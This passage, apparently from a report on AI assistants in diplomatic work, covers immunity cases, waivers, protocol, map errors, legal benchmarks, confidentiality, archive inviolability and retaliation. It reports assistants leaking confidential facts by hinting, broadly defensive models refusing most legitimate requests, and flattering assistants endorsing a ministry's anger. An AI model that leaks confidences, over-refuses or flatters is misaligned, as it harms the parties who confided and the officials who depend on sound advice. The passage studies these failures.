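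Oddly, Britain could have prosecuted her husband if he had been driving home from work, but it couldn't prosecute her. Sir Ivor Roberts, a former British ambassador, called the claim that she was immune "a palpable absurdity". Roberts also edited the handbook that the judges cited for the rule that a waiver must be express, so even experts disagreed about the case. In July 2020 the two governments agreed to remove the families' immunity from prosecution in future cases. An assistant will get the law wrong if it applies the current arrangement to an accident in 2019, or the 2019 arrangement to an accident now.

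In February 2021 a court in Virginia heard that Sacoolas had herself worked for US intelligence, so the waiver for employees might have covered her after all. That would depend on how Washington had notified London of her status, not only on her job.

In October 2022 she pleaded guilty by video link to causing death by careless driving, and she received an eight-month suspended sentence. Her immunity did not prevent her prosecution because, under Article 39, it had ended when she left. The practical obstacle was that the United States refused to extradite her.

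A model that had memorised the Convention could still have got the Dunn case wrong, because the decisive document was an agreement about one base. An assistant should first ask what status the sending state notified for the driver, whether the driver is a local national or resident, whether the trip was official, and what waivers or agreements applied on that date. If the official doesn't know, the assistant should give an answer for each possibility and say which record would settle the question.

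The Independent's *Officials lost opportunities to influence US on Dunn suspect's immunity* reports that an independent review in 2025 concluded that the Foreign Office had failed to treat the case as a crisis and had lost "opportunities to influence" Washington once the US asserted immunity. An assistant that correctly reported in the first days that the suspect was immune should also have put a forceful request for a waiver at the top of its list of actions.

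### Requests to exploit immunity

The diplomatic bag is the package in which a mission and its capital send each other documents and equipment. Under Article 27, the receiving state may not open or detain it, even on suspicion. Denza explains that under the older custom, a state that suspected a bag could challenge it, and the sending state then chose between taking it back unopened and letting officials of both countries look inside. The 1961 conference dropped this option to protect confidential communication, so little now stops a mission from smuggling except its own good conduct.

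Suppose an official asks an assistant how to pack twelve cases of wine in the diplomatic bag for a colleague's family wedding. The assistant should decline and explain in a sentence that the bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. It should then add that Article 36 lets diplomats import goods for personal use free of customs duty, so the wine can probably be imported lawfully and openly with a form.

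An AI assistant shouldn't refuse every question about diplomatic bags. Couriers need to know how to label one, and a customs officer may want to know whether X-raying one is allowed, which is something governments disagree about. The assistant should refuse if a plan depends on hiding something from the receiving state or on using an official privilege for private gain.

Some diplomatic manoeuvres are open and lawful but still look like abuse. In December 2013 American officers arrested Devyani Khobragade, India's deputy consul general in New York, on charges of visa fraud over a domestic worker's pay. As a consular officer she had no immunity for private acts. India transferred her to its UN mission, the United States accepted the new accreditation, and in March 2014 a judge dismissed the indictment because she had acquired full immunity. Prosecutors indicted her again within days, when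 she was in India and no longer accredited. An assistant can explain this precedent, and the resentment it caused, to a ministry that asks, but it should not help the ministry notify a host country of an appointment to a post that doesn't exist.

The same distinction applies after an accident. If an officer asks whether a colleague who has just killed a cyclist may legally fly home, the assistant should answer truthfully and advise the embassy to call its capital before the colleague leaves, since the government may want to waive immunity. It should not help the colleague delete the recording from the car's camera.

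If an assistant does help, the law may not provide a remedy. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot dead a policewoman, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain broke off relations, and everyone in the building went home under immunity. Governments have kept the rules despite such cases, because weaker rules would also leave their own diplomats less protected.

### Rank, titles and notes

Ambassadors once fought over precedence because it brought honours and direct access to the sovereign. The Congress of Vienna largely ended this in 1815 by ranking them by how long they had served at their post, so the envoy of a tiny state can sit above that of a great power. The 1961 Convention keeps this rule but applies it within classes, so a chargé d'affaires, who runs a mission without being an ambassador, ranks below every ambassador even after ten years in the job. Article 16 also lets host states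 keep their customs about the Pope's envoy, whom many Catholic countries place first.

An assistant that sorts a guest list by date alone can therefore get two places wrong, and at a multilateral meeting, date may not determine the order at all. The UN General Assembly draws lots for the first seat, then seats the other delegations in English alphabetical order from there. For a dinner in a national capital, the assistant needs the host's current list of diplomats. It can't count on having seen one in training, and the State Department stopped publishing its list in 2020.

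The title "Minister" can refer to a politician in a government or to a career diplomat who ranks below the ambassador in an embassy. An assistant that finds "Minister Tanaka" on a list should check which one it is before addressing a letter or suggesting a seat. Titles also affect immunity. The State Department counts anyone notified as a minister, counselor, secretary or attaché as a diplomatic agent, with the fullest immunity, so calling an embassy's office manager "attaché" to be polite suggests protection that the person may not have.

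The formal note matters most when a state uses it to change someone's legal position. States usually request and grant waivers by note, and an English judge has held that a waiver must be intended as one and "unequivocally communicated". A warm email promising that the embassy "will cooperate fully" falls short of that. A proper note might contain this sentence:

> The Embassy has the honour to inform the Ministry that its Government waives the immunity of Mr Okafor from criminal jurisdiction in respect of the accident of 3 May.

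An assistant asked to shorten the waiver might write that the government "waives the immunity of Mr Okafor". This reads better but waives much more, because it arguably allows a civil suit and charges over unrelated events. Even the long version does not waive the immunity of his wife, who might be a witness. If the government also wants to allow a civil suit, it must separately waive immunity from enforcement of the judgment, or the family may win and collect nothing.

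### Names, flags and maps

Where states disagree about who governs a place, using even an accurate label can imply support for one side, as NHK found with its Chinese subtitles. The United States and Taiwan, for example, deal with each other through two representative offices instead of embassies, so an American invitation to "the Ambassador of Taiwan" would contradict Washington's policy. Yet the staff of Taiwan's office have certain immunities under a 2013 agreement between the two offices, so an assistant can't infer a person's legal protection from whether the host country recognises their government.

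No list of names suits everyone. Many EU documents have an asterisk after "Kosovo", with a footnote saying that the name does not prejudge its status, because some member states don't recognise Kosovo. An assistant that deletes the asterisk as clutter removes what made the text acceptable to those states. Flags also change. Syria's new authorities replaced the national flag after the Assad government fell in December 2024, but a model may still produce the old one because it appears far more often in the training data. The assistant should follow the ministry's approved list of names, flags and boundaries, and ask about any place that isn't on it.

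AI-made maps can get even undisputed geography wrong. In July 2026, at an international AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, the State Department's presentation on new health agreements included a map of Africa that mislabelled every country. It showed Nigeria landlocked in the Sahara, Mozambique in the Horn of Africa, and Ivory Coast on the wrong side of the continent. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, says the image carried a watermark indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said it was investigating.

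The department called the map "an unfortunate error", according to DeFrank (2026) in *State Department Map Incorrectly Labels African Countries at AIDS Conference*. It took full responsibility for the confusion caused to "our African partners" and said that a team member had changed the slides in a hurry. Attendees had already posted screenshots, and one LinkedIn post drew about 40,000 views. OECD's *US State Department AI-Generated Map Error Causes Misinformation at AIDS Conference* records the harm as reputational. That seems right, since the map won't change any borders, but it made the department look as though it didn't know where African countries were while it was presenting agreements with their governments.

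An image generator can produce something that looks like a map without looking up where anything is. The remedy is to have the assistant call ordinary mapping software with a boundary file that the ministry has approved. Checking by eye would have caught the errors in this map, but it might miss those in a better one. A map of Africa also has to show Western Sahara somehow. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over it in 2020, but the Sahrawi Republic, which claims the same territory, is a member of the African Union. If a generated map placed every country correctly but omitted the border between Morocco and Western Sahara, most officials in Washington would see nothing wrong, while some of the African delegates would notice at once.

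### How much law do models know?

The best available evidence comes from law school exams. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. Some require long written answers, which three language models grade against the professor's solution. Only the lowest of the three grades counts, because models may overrate answers like their own. On a sample of 50 answers, the panel's grades were closer to the experts' average than an individual expert's usually were.

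GPT-5 did best on the written questions, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. In a later round of multiple-choice questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 52.4%, while guessing would score about 6%. For each question, the models had to identify which of several statements were true, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so these scores understate their accuracy on individual statements. A model that judged each of four statements independently would need to be right about 85% of the time to score 52%. These models date from early 2026 at the latest, so the current leaders probably do better.

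Models scored higher on international law than on Swiss law, perhaps because treaties are public and discussed in many languages. That is encouraging for ministries, but the main results don't separate diplomatic law from the rest of international law, so they can't show whether a model would distinguish the first secretary from the office manager. An exam also supplies all the facts a student needs, whereas the hard part of the Dunn case was finding the 1995 agreement.

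Two of the weaknesses that Fan and colleagues found are easy to work around. Models sometimes cited legal authorities that were wrong or didn't exist, so an official should ask for the article number and read the article. Even the reasoning models scored markedly lower when a question was phrased negatively. A busy official might well ask such a question, for example "Which of these five people is not immune?" It is safer to ask about each person separately and to give the assistant the treaty and any local agreements.

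## What must an AI keep confidential, and from whom?

An official who asks an assistant about a colleague's immunity has to tell it who the colleague is and what happened, and the embassy may want to keep both confidential. For many diplomatic questions, the assistant needs confidential facts to give a good answer but must then leave them out of what it writes for anyone else. An instruction to "keep secrets" is too simple, because diplomats pass most confidences on to someone, and the rules about whom they may tell vary.

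### Five kinds of confidence

| Kind | What stays confidential | What diplomats may pass on | A likely mistake by an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified material | The whole document | Its contents, to people with clearance who need them | Summarising it in an ordinary email |
| Private talks | The content, and sometimes the fact of the meeting | A report to the diplomat's own capital | Using a remark in a press line |
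| Chatham House Rule | Who spoke and who attended | The content, to anyone | Writing "a Nordic ambassador" when only one came |
| Non-paper | Its official authorship | The ideas, among the delegations that have it | Citing it as a government's position |
| Told to a mediator alone | Everything, above all from the other party | Whatever the party allows | Letting it shape advice to the other party |

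Classified material is the easiest for software to handle because the government marks it and can keep it off a system, as the State Department does with StateChat. Other kinds of confidential material seldom carry a reliable label. A non-paper, for example, is an unsigned text, usually without a letterhead, that a government hands over to test an idea it can later disown, so an assistant that adds the embassy's name defeats the document's purpose.

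Confidentiality often helps organisations gain access. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises suspected violations of the laws of war privately with the governments and armed groups concerned. ICRC staff members Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) write in *Inviolability in the digital era* that this makes parties more candid and more willing to let the organisation into places such as prisons. A leaked exchange could end that access and endanger field staff.

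### Contextual integrity

People who call something secret usually mean that it is secret from somebody in particular. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists five elements of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", or the condition under which the information is shared.

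Suppose the ambassador of an island state tells a friendly mission at the UN, "Between us, my minister can live with 'takes note' in paragraph 12." Changing any one of five elements can turn a proper disclosure into a breach: who shares the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

| Element | In this message | A change that would breach the norm |
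|---|---|---|
| Sender | The ambassador | An assistant that handles the ambassador's email volunteers it |
| Recipient | The friendly mission | The delegation that is pushing for "welcomes" |
| Subject | The island's government | A third government, which had confided in the ambassador |
| Type | A fallback position on one paragraph | The minister's medical history |
| Condition | In confidence, to plan the negotiation | The friendly mission uses it to extract a favour |

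The friendly mission will probably report the remark to its own capital, and the ambassador will expect that. When diplomats say "between us," they normally include the listener's capital, though friends who say it would not include the listener's employer. An assistant that takes the phrase in its everyday sense would leave the remark out of the cable, where it is most useful.

The theory fits diplomacy imperfectly. Nissenbaum was concerned with people's privacy, and a state has a weaker claim to secrecy than a patient. Two governments may also disagree about which norm applied to a conversation, and an existing norm can protect wrongdoing as well as candour. The five elements are still a good checklist, because an official who uses them has to say who may know a fact and on what terms.

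### The mediator's assistant

Suppose a UN envoy is mediating between governments A and B. In public, A insists that B withdraw its troops before any talks about prisoners. A has told only the envoy that it would accept withdrawal and talks "in parallel". The envoy's team keeps its notes in an AI assistant that both delegations can also use to ask about the draft agreement. B's delegate asks the assistant what wording A would accept.

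A helpful assistant might suggest that the two processes begin "in parallel", adding that this gives each side something and that A may well find it workable. Although the suggestion is a standard one and quotes nothing from the notes, B's delegate knows the assistant has read them, and now has good reason to think that A will drop its public demand. B can then assume A will accept "in parallel" and start by asking for the prisoners first.

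Refusing only this question is not much better. If the assistant suggests wording for nine other paragraphs but declines to for this one, B learns that A has confided something about it.

Computer scientists have a stricter standard, called non-interference, under which B must get the same answer whatever A has confided. If $q$ is B's question, $p$ the public record, and $s$ and $s'$ any two things that A might have told the envoy, then

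$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid q, p, s) = \Pr(\text{answer} \mid q, p, s').$$

If A had told the envoy that it would never move, a helpful assistant with access to the notes would not have called "in parallel" workable. The assistant's answer depends on the secret, so it fails the standard.

Simulated negotiations suggest that agents leak private facts more often through hints and partial disclosure than by stating them in full. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4 had to work out for themselves which facts were private. They fully disclosed 11.0% of the private items and partly disclosed or hinted at 48.8%. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), agents trained to protect their principals still leaked information by volunteering a supporting fact nobody had asked for. An agent can also reveal how close it is to its limit through the timing and size of its concessions, according to *Behavioral Privacy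 Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026). In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues recovered up to 82% of four-digit secrets from answers that never mentioned them.

The envoy could tell the assistant to refuse every question about the other side's intentions. This satisfies the standard if the refusal is uniform, but models that refuse broadly also tend to refuse people they should help. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as go-betweens that had to protect a principal from a probing counterparty. On new test cases, the three most defensive models leaked in 1% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 82%. The more selective models leaked in 18% and wrongly refused in 9%. Better instructions and extra training moved models along this trade-off but did not remove it.

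Separate memories are a second option. *AIM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels each memory private or public, and the software keeps private ones out of other users' searches. This protection depends heavily on the labels. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants that serve many people from one shared memory. In its office scenarios, GPT-5.4 broke the access rules in 33.9% of the relevant tests when it could see the full history, and in 19.9% when the system retrieved only selected records and took account of who was asking. With selective retrieval, the share of correct, complete answers to authorised users fell from 89.6% to 76.0%.

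The filter doesn't seem to have caused that fall in usefulness. In the office scenarios, retrieval without the filter scored 74.0% on usefulness and still broke the rules in 29.8% of tests, so adding the filter barely reduced usefulness there. In the medical scenarios, though, it cut usefulness from 64.8% to 37.1%. Regardless of the effect on usefulness, one breach in five tests is far too many for a peace process.

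The safest way to answer B's question is to use an assistant that has only public sources, such as A's speeches, votes and past agreements. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) starts from the same premise, that limiting what reaches a model is more reliable than constraining it afterwards. The envoy's assistant might still suggest "in parallel", since it is a common formula, but this would reveal nothing about A's confidences. The envoy has to tell B that the assistant cannot see the notes. Otherwise B may mistake a lucky guess for a leak, which would hurt A as much as a real one.

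But mediators are useful largely because they know both parties' fallback positions, and an assistant limited to public sources can't use that knowledge. The envoy can keep a second assistant that only the mediation team can use, have it look for overlap between the positions, and put the same proposal to both parties at once. If each party answers the envoy privately, and the envoy announces only whether both accepted, a party that refuses won't learn whether the other accepted.

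*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested something similar with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half the experiment, after a pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and drafted an improved version that took effect only if both accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, and the gains came from added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People in this group rated their final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without this help, though some of the difference may come from enjoying the interview.

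The experiment measured satisfaction and acceptance, so it can't show whether the proposals revealed confidential information. A clause about fast payment, for example, could easily reveal that the seller was short of cash. The design also relied on timing, since a buyer loses little by admitting to an urgent deadline once the price is fixed. But governments negotiate with each other repeatedly, so a fallback position is still worth concealing long after an agreement is signed.

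### How well do models keep confidences?

The main tests cover everyday privacy rather than diplomacy, but some of the tasks resemble diplomatic work. ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, uses meeting transcripts in which people discuss a colleague's secret, such as a health problem, before the colleague joins. The model then has to write a summary for everyone or a list of tasks for the colleague. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to protect privacy. PrivacyLens, from 2024, tested agents that could look through emails and files before writing a message. Models often said a disclosure was unacceptable when asked, but made it anyway, and GPT-4 leaked information in about a quarter of cases.

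Those models are long out of date. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent ones, and its test was harder. Each model was given a memory of roughly 147 facts about an invented person and had to write to dozens of recipients, including doctors, landlords and employers. The same fact could be essential to share with one recipient and improper to share with another.

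| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In the first column, a fact counts as leaked if it reached any wrong recipient in any of five attempts at each message. This standard is strict, but a single disclosure is enough to break confidentiality. If each message has a probability $p$ of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent messages reveals it is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2%, the chance over 40 messages is about 55%. GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with repeated attempts. A pilot that checks a few dozen drafts could therefore miss a problem that an embassy would encounter within months.

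Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. A model decided which facts were improper to share, and the researchers kept only clear-cut cases, so the figures are weak evidence about borderline ones.

An AI assistant can reveal a secret that no single record contains by combining several records. One file might give the dates when a minister is free, another the code name of a meeting, and a third the hotel where a hostile government's envoy will attend it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 288 cases of this kind, using ordinary tasks that didn't need the secret. A small model repeatedly stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% when it had the whole history. Removing the clues that linked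 the records could prevent this even when the sensitive details stayed visible. A ministry that redacts names and dates but leaves a shared code name in place may therefore protect very little.

Researchers have also tried to train models to judge information flows. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training a model on synthetic cases and rewarding it for reasoning about contextual integrity before it answers. A simple reward that checks the output for forbidden words would pass a reply telling B that A "has some room on sequencing".

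Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, instead had 599 people compare pairs of messages written by AI agents and explain which details were improper or missing. A language model then used those explanations to score new messages during training. The researchers report that small models trained this way came closer to human norms. Any two annotators agreed on whether a message leaked information only 78% of the time. The annotators were members of the public judging everyday situations. A ministry would need diplomats as annotators, and they might not agree more often.

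Other training can undo the progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for helpfulness could start to volunteer private details where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents also disclosed more after seeing other agents disclose. Human diplomats deliberately choose which confidences to trade, while an assistant that merely copies the tone of the conversation does not.

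### Does inviolability cover a prompt?

An assistant leaves a copy of each conversation somewhere, even if it never discloses anything to the wrong person. Delegates wrote Article 24 of the Vienna Convention in 1961 with paper in mind. It makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so the receiving state may not search or seize them and must protect them.

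Suppose the Kenyan embassy in Paris drafts a note with a chatbot that an American company runs on servers in Ireland. Diplomatic law probably protects the draft. CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says this protection includes official correspondence in electronic form. It is less certain that the protection extends to the company's own log of who typed what and when.

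The text may still be protected after the embassy gives it to a company. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that data remain part of an organisation's archives as long as it keeps some control over them. They cite a test from the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, under which control means being able to "access, modify and delete the data or transfer it". Denza likewise thinks that Article 24 of the Convention must cover cyberspace and computer storage outside the receiving state. Raab-Gray and Marelli work for an organisation that benefits from a broad reading and write mainly about international organisations, but their argument is persuasive. On this test, a contract that lets the embassy delete its prompts puts it in a much stronger position than a consumer account whose logs it can't control.

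It is also unclear which governments must respect the archive. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that electronic archives are inviolable. According to CCDCOE, the manual's experts disagreed about whether every state, or only the receiving state, must respect archives stored on private servers. Both views bar France, the receiving state, from reading the Kenyan prompts. The disagreement leaves it unclear whether Ireland, where the server is, and the United States, where the company is, are also barred. *Immunity in cyberspace* (2026), from former British ambassador Antony Stokes's newsletter Ambassador at Large, describes the disagreement more broadly, as being about how far protection extends to archives outside the mission. CCDCOE's narrower account is probably safer to rely on because it cites the exact paragraph of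 the manual. Stokes adds that no court has yet tested diplomatic immunity in cyberspace.

The Convention has two other gaps. It binds only states, so the embassy needs a contract to stop the company's own staff from reading its prompts or using them for training. Article 24 also protects only the archives of missions, so an official who types the same prompt at the foreign ministry in Nairobi has to rely on other rules, such as state immunity. Governments also regularly hack each other's missions despite their legal duties. The victims condemn the hacking, and the hackers offer no legal defence.

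### Data embassies and the Luxembourg agreement

Some governments and organisations have settled these questions by treaty. Estonia keeps copies of important state data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the servers much as the Vienna Convention protects a diplomatic mission. The ICRC signed its own agreement with Luxembourg in June 2022, and it took effect in September 2023.

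Raab-Gray and Marelli explain how this agreement fills the gaps. Its definition of archives covers all data that the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever they are, and the equipment that stores them. Luxembourg may not interfere "by cyber means" or intercept data in transit. Its officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without permission, although the agreement presumes permission in a fire. In an ordinary commercial cloud, where customers share servers, the ICRC probably has no "premises" to protect, but its data still count as archives.

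Austria pointed out in its 2024 statement on cyber activities and international law that the agreements behind these protections bind only the parties. Luxembourg's promise not to read the ICRC's data therefore does not bind any other government. Austria does think that a cyber operation that destroyed government data in a data embassy might violate the sovereignty of both the host and the owner.

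An AI assistant's model has to run inside the protected data centre. If the software stores its files in Luxembourg but sends each prompt to a company's model elsewhere, the most sensitive text leaves the centre with every question. A ministry can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own servers, at home or in a data embassy. That removes the outside company, but it doesn't help the envoy whose assistant answers both A and B.

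### Records, oversight and freedom of information

Officials must also keep records and sometimes release them. American agencies must preserve records of their official business, which can include exchanges with a chatbot. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. They were fairly harmless, and in one he asked which podcasts to appear on, but a foreign secretary's prompts might be more sensitive.

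Disclosure laws usually include exceptions for diplomacy. The British act lets officials withhold information that another state gave in confidence, if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The information counts as confidential for as long as the state can reasonably expect it to be, given the terms or circumstances in which it was shared. This test closely resembles Nissenbaum's condition of transmission. An assistant can record the condition when it files a note, for example "told to the envoy alone, 3 May", so that an official handling a disclosure request years later knows what was promised.

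Keeping information from another government does not justify keeping it from a ministry's own auditors, courts or parliament. A review like the one into the Dunn case needs records of what officials knew and when. Deleting an assistant's conversations after 30 days may protect sources, but it may also break the law and remove the only evidence that bad advice came from the assistant.

The ministry can keep a fact in its archive even after the assistant stops recalling it. *GateMem* tests whether an assistant stops revealing a fact after a user asks it to forget, but not whether the fact has been deleted from every database. A remaining copy would be a serious shortcoming for a private person, but a ministry may want one. The assistant could then no longer use what A told it in confidence when drafting for anyone else, while people with the legal authority to open the sealed record could still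 do so.

Before a party confides anything, the mediator's assistant should say who can read the record and how long the organisation keeps it, so that the party can decide whether to save its fallback position for an unrecorded conversation with the envoy. Telling the party "This stays between us" would be untrue if an archive keeps the transcript and a court could order its release.

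## How should an AI advise on reciprocity and retaliation?

A government that learns a rival has obtained its confidential information will usually look for a way to respond. It might stop sharing drafts, cancel a meeting or, if it blames a spy in the rival's embassy, expel someone. These are all forms of reciprocity, and the official choosing among them may well ask an AI assistant for options. The advice is useful only if it accounts for how the other side will interpret the response and stays within a few firm legal limits. It must also be based on something that really happened, which can be hard to guarantee.

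### Exact exchange and general goodwill

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in a 1986 article, *Reciprocity in International Relations*. In specific reciprocity, identified partners exchange things of equal value in a set order. A vote swap between two embassies is an example, because each government knows what it owes, to whom, and at which election. In diffuse reciprocity, a government behaves well towards a group of states because it expects the group to behave well in return over the years, and nobody keeps exact accounts.

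A state that relies on diffuse reciprocity can support others for a decade and get little back. Specific reciprocity guards against that, but only if both sides agree on what counts as equal. They seldom agree during a quarrel, because each side tends to see the injury it suffered as larger than the one it caused.

A crude model shows why this matters. If one government expels $x$ diplomats and every reply is $r$ times the size of the act before it, the $n$th reply is

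$$x_n = x\,r^n.$$

If one government expels three diplomats and each side then replies with exactly the same number ($r = 1$), the exchange can continue at three indefinitely. If each reply is one and a half times the last, the fourth reply is about 15 people. If each reply is half the last, the second is less than one person and the exchange ends. Real governments soon run out of diplomats or patience, but a slightly smaller reply is still the surest way to stop.

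Timing matters too, because a late reply looks like a new provocation rather than an answer to a particular act. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in its presidential election. President Putin expelled nobody in return and invited the children of American diplomats to a New Year party at the Kremlin. The following July, after Congress had voted for new sanctions, he announced that the US mission would have to cut 755 staff, many of them local Russian employees. Moscow could say that it was responding to the December expulsions, but Washington answered a month later by closing Russia's consulate in San Francisco.

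### Three diplomats and a request for options

Suppose a foreign government declares three of a ministry's diplomats *personae non gratae* (unwelcome persons), gives them a week to leave, and says only that their activities were "incompatible with their status". That phrase is usually a polite accusation of spying. An official at the ministry asks the assistant how to respond.

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, the receiving state may declare diplomats persona non grata at any time "and without having to explain its decision". The ministry can ask for reasons but has no right to them, so a draft that claims a legal right to proof is wrong. If the ministry doesn't recall the three diplomats within a reasonable time, the receiving state can refuse to recognise them as members of the mission.

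The rule also applies to the ministry's reply, so the ministry can lawfully expel three people who have done nothing wrong. An assistant that copies the style of past notes may write that their activities, too, were incompatible with their status, which would falsely accuse three named people. The note only needs to say that the ministry has decided to declare them *personae non gratae*. The Convention uses that term only for diplomatic staff, so if the ministry wants an embassy driver to leave, it should declare the driver "not acceptable".

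The replies below run roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Reply | What it signals | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Note of protest | The ministry objects but would like to stop here | It looks weak at home if the expulsion was public |
| Summoning the ambassador | The same objection, with publicity | The minister takes a tone before the facts are clear |
| Postponing a visit or talks | The quarrel now has a cost | The ministry may need the talks more |
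| Expelling one or two diplomats | An answer, with an offer to end it | The other side may take it as an admission |
| Expelling three of similar rank, with the same deadline | The score is even | The other side may count differently |
| Expelling three and refusing to accept successors | The ministry wants a smaller embassy there for good | The other side can easily copy it |
| Expelling more than three | The first expulsion was unjustified and will cost more than it gained | Another round |

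The order isn't fixed. Cancelling a president's visit may hurt far more than expelling two attachés.

When another government expels three of a ministry's diplomats, the usual response is to expel three of theirs, mainly because equal numbers are easy for both publics to understand. The effect can still be quite unequal. If the ministry had eight diplomats in the other capital and the other government has 60 in the ministry's, the ministry has lost 38% of its embassy's diplomats and would remove 5% of theirs. Matching the percentage would mean expelling about 23 people, which other countries would not consider proportionate. The assistant should therefore ask what jobs the three expelled diplomats did, because losing the whole visa section does different harm from losing a cultural attaché.

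Matching the other side's retaliation exactly sometimes ends a quarrel, though usually because one side decides to stop. In September 1985, after the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky defected, Britain expelled 25 Soviet officials and the Soviet Union expelled 25 Britons. Britain then expelled six more, the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain did not retaliate again.

When a ministry asks how to respond to the expulsion of three of its diplomats, the most useful answer is probably two or three possible replies, each with the other side's likely next move. The assistant might write: "An equal expulsion is lawful, and the other government will expect it. If you announce it this week and tell them privately that you consider the matter closed, the dispute may well end there. It would help to check first whether any of your three diplomats was doing intelligence work, because the other government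 may publish evidence." A flattering assistant will tend to find the ministry's anger justified, so the official should also ask how the other government would describe the same reply.

### Where "do as they did" breaks the law

The advice "do as they did" works for expulsions because a state may always expel a diplomat. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. A countermeasure would normally break a legal obligation, but the law excuses it because it responds to another state's breach. An example could be suspending landing rights guaranteed by a treaty because the other state has stopped honouring that treaty.

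The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. A countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, and it must be commensurate with the injury. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. Whatever the other state has done, Article 50 forbids countermeasures that breach certain obligations, including the duty to respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents.

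| What the other state did | May the ministry copy it? | A lawful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expelled three diplomats | Yes | The same, or less |
| Applied a rule of the Convention as narrowly as its terms allow | Yes, under Article 47 | The same narrow application |
| Arrested an attaché | No | Demand release, then expel diplomats |
| Opened the diplomatic bag | No | Protest, then expel diplomats |
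| Searched the embassy | No | Break off relations or go to court, if a court has jurisdiction |

Article 47 (second row) lets a state apply a rule restrictively because the other state applies the same rule restrictively to the first state's mission, but it does not let a state break the rule because the other state did.

Iran in effect argued from reciprocity to justify the embassy seizure of 1979. Its government pointed to a long history of American interference, including involvement in the coup of 1953. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that even if Iran could prove all this, it would not justify holding the hostages, because diplomatic law supplies its own remedies. A state that objects to a mission's conduct can expel the diplomats and, in the worst case, break off relations. The Court called these rules "a self-contained regime". It allowed that police may briefly hold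 a diplomat caught committing an assault, but to stop the crime rather than to retaliate.

The United States could have seized the Iranian diplomats still in Washington, as Iran had seized American diplomats in Tehran. Instead, it ordered most of them to leave in December 1979 and broke off relations the following April. Mexico faced a similar choice in April 2024, when Ecuadorian police broke into its embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice. An assistant that always recommended responding in kind would have advised Mexico to send police into the Ecuadorian embassy in Mexico City.

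This limit on retaliation gives some advantage to whoever breaks the rules first, because the victim may not reply in kind. But almost every government has some earlier grievance it could cite, so an exception for retaliation would leave hardly any embassy protected. The two governments would also lose the diplomats they need to end the dispute. If an official asks about copying an unlawful act, the assistant should say plainly that it is unlawful and then describe the harshest lawful reply, since that is probably what the official wants to know.

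### How hawkish are the models?

An assistant can know the law and still lean towards harsher or milder replies than the ministry would choose. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI data company Scale AI tested eight models for such leanings in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

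*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each is a multiple-choice question with two or three answers. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the border or quickly move troops into the disputed area. The experts wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", and the researchers then substituted real countries. This produced 66,473 questions, according to an earlier version of the study.

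The escalation score is an average of averages:

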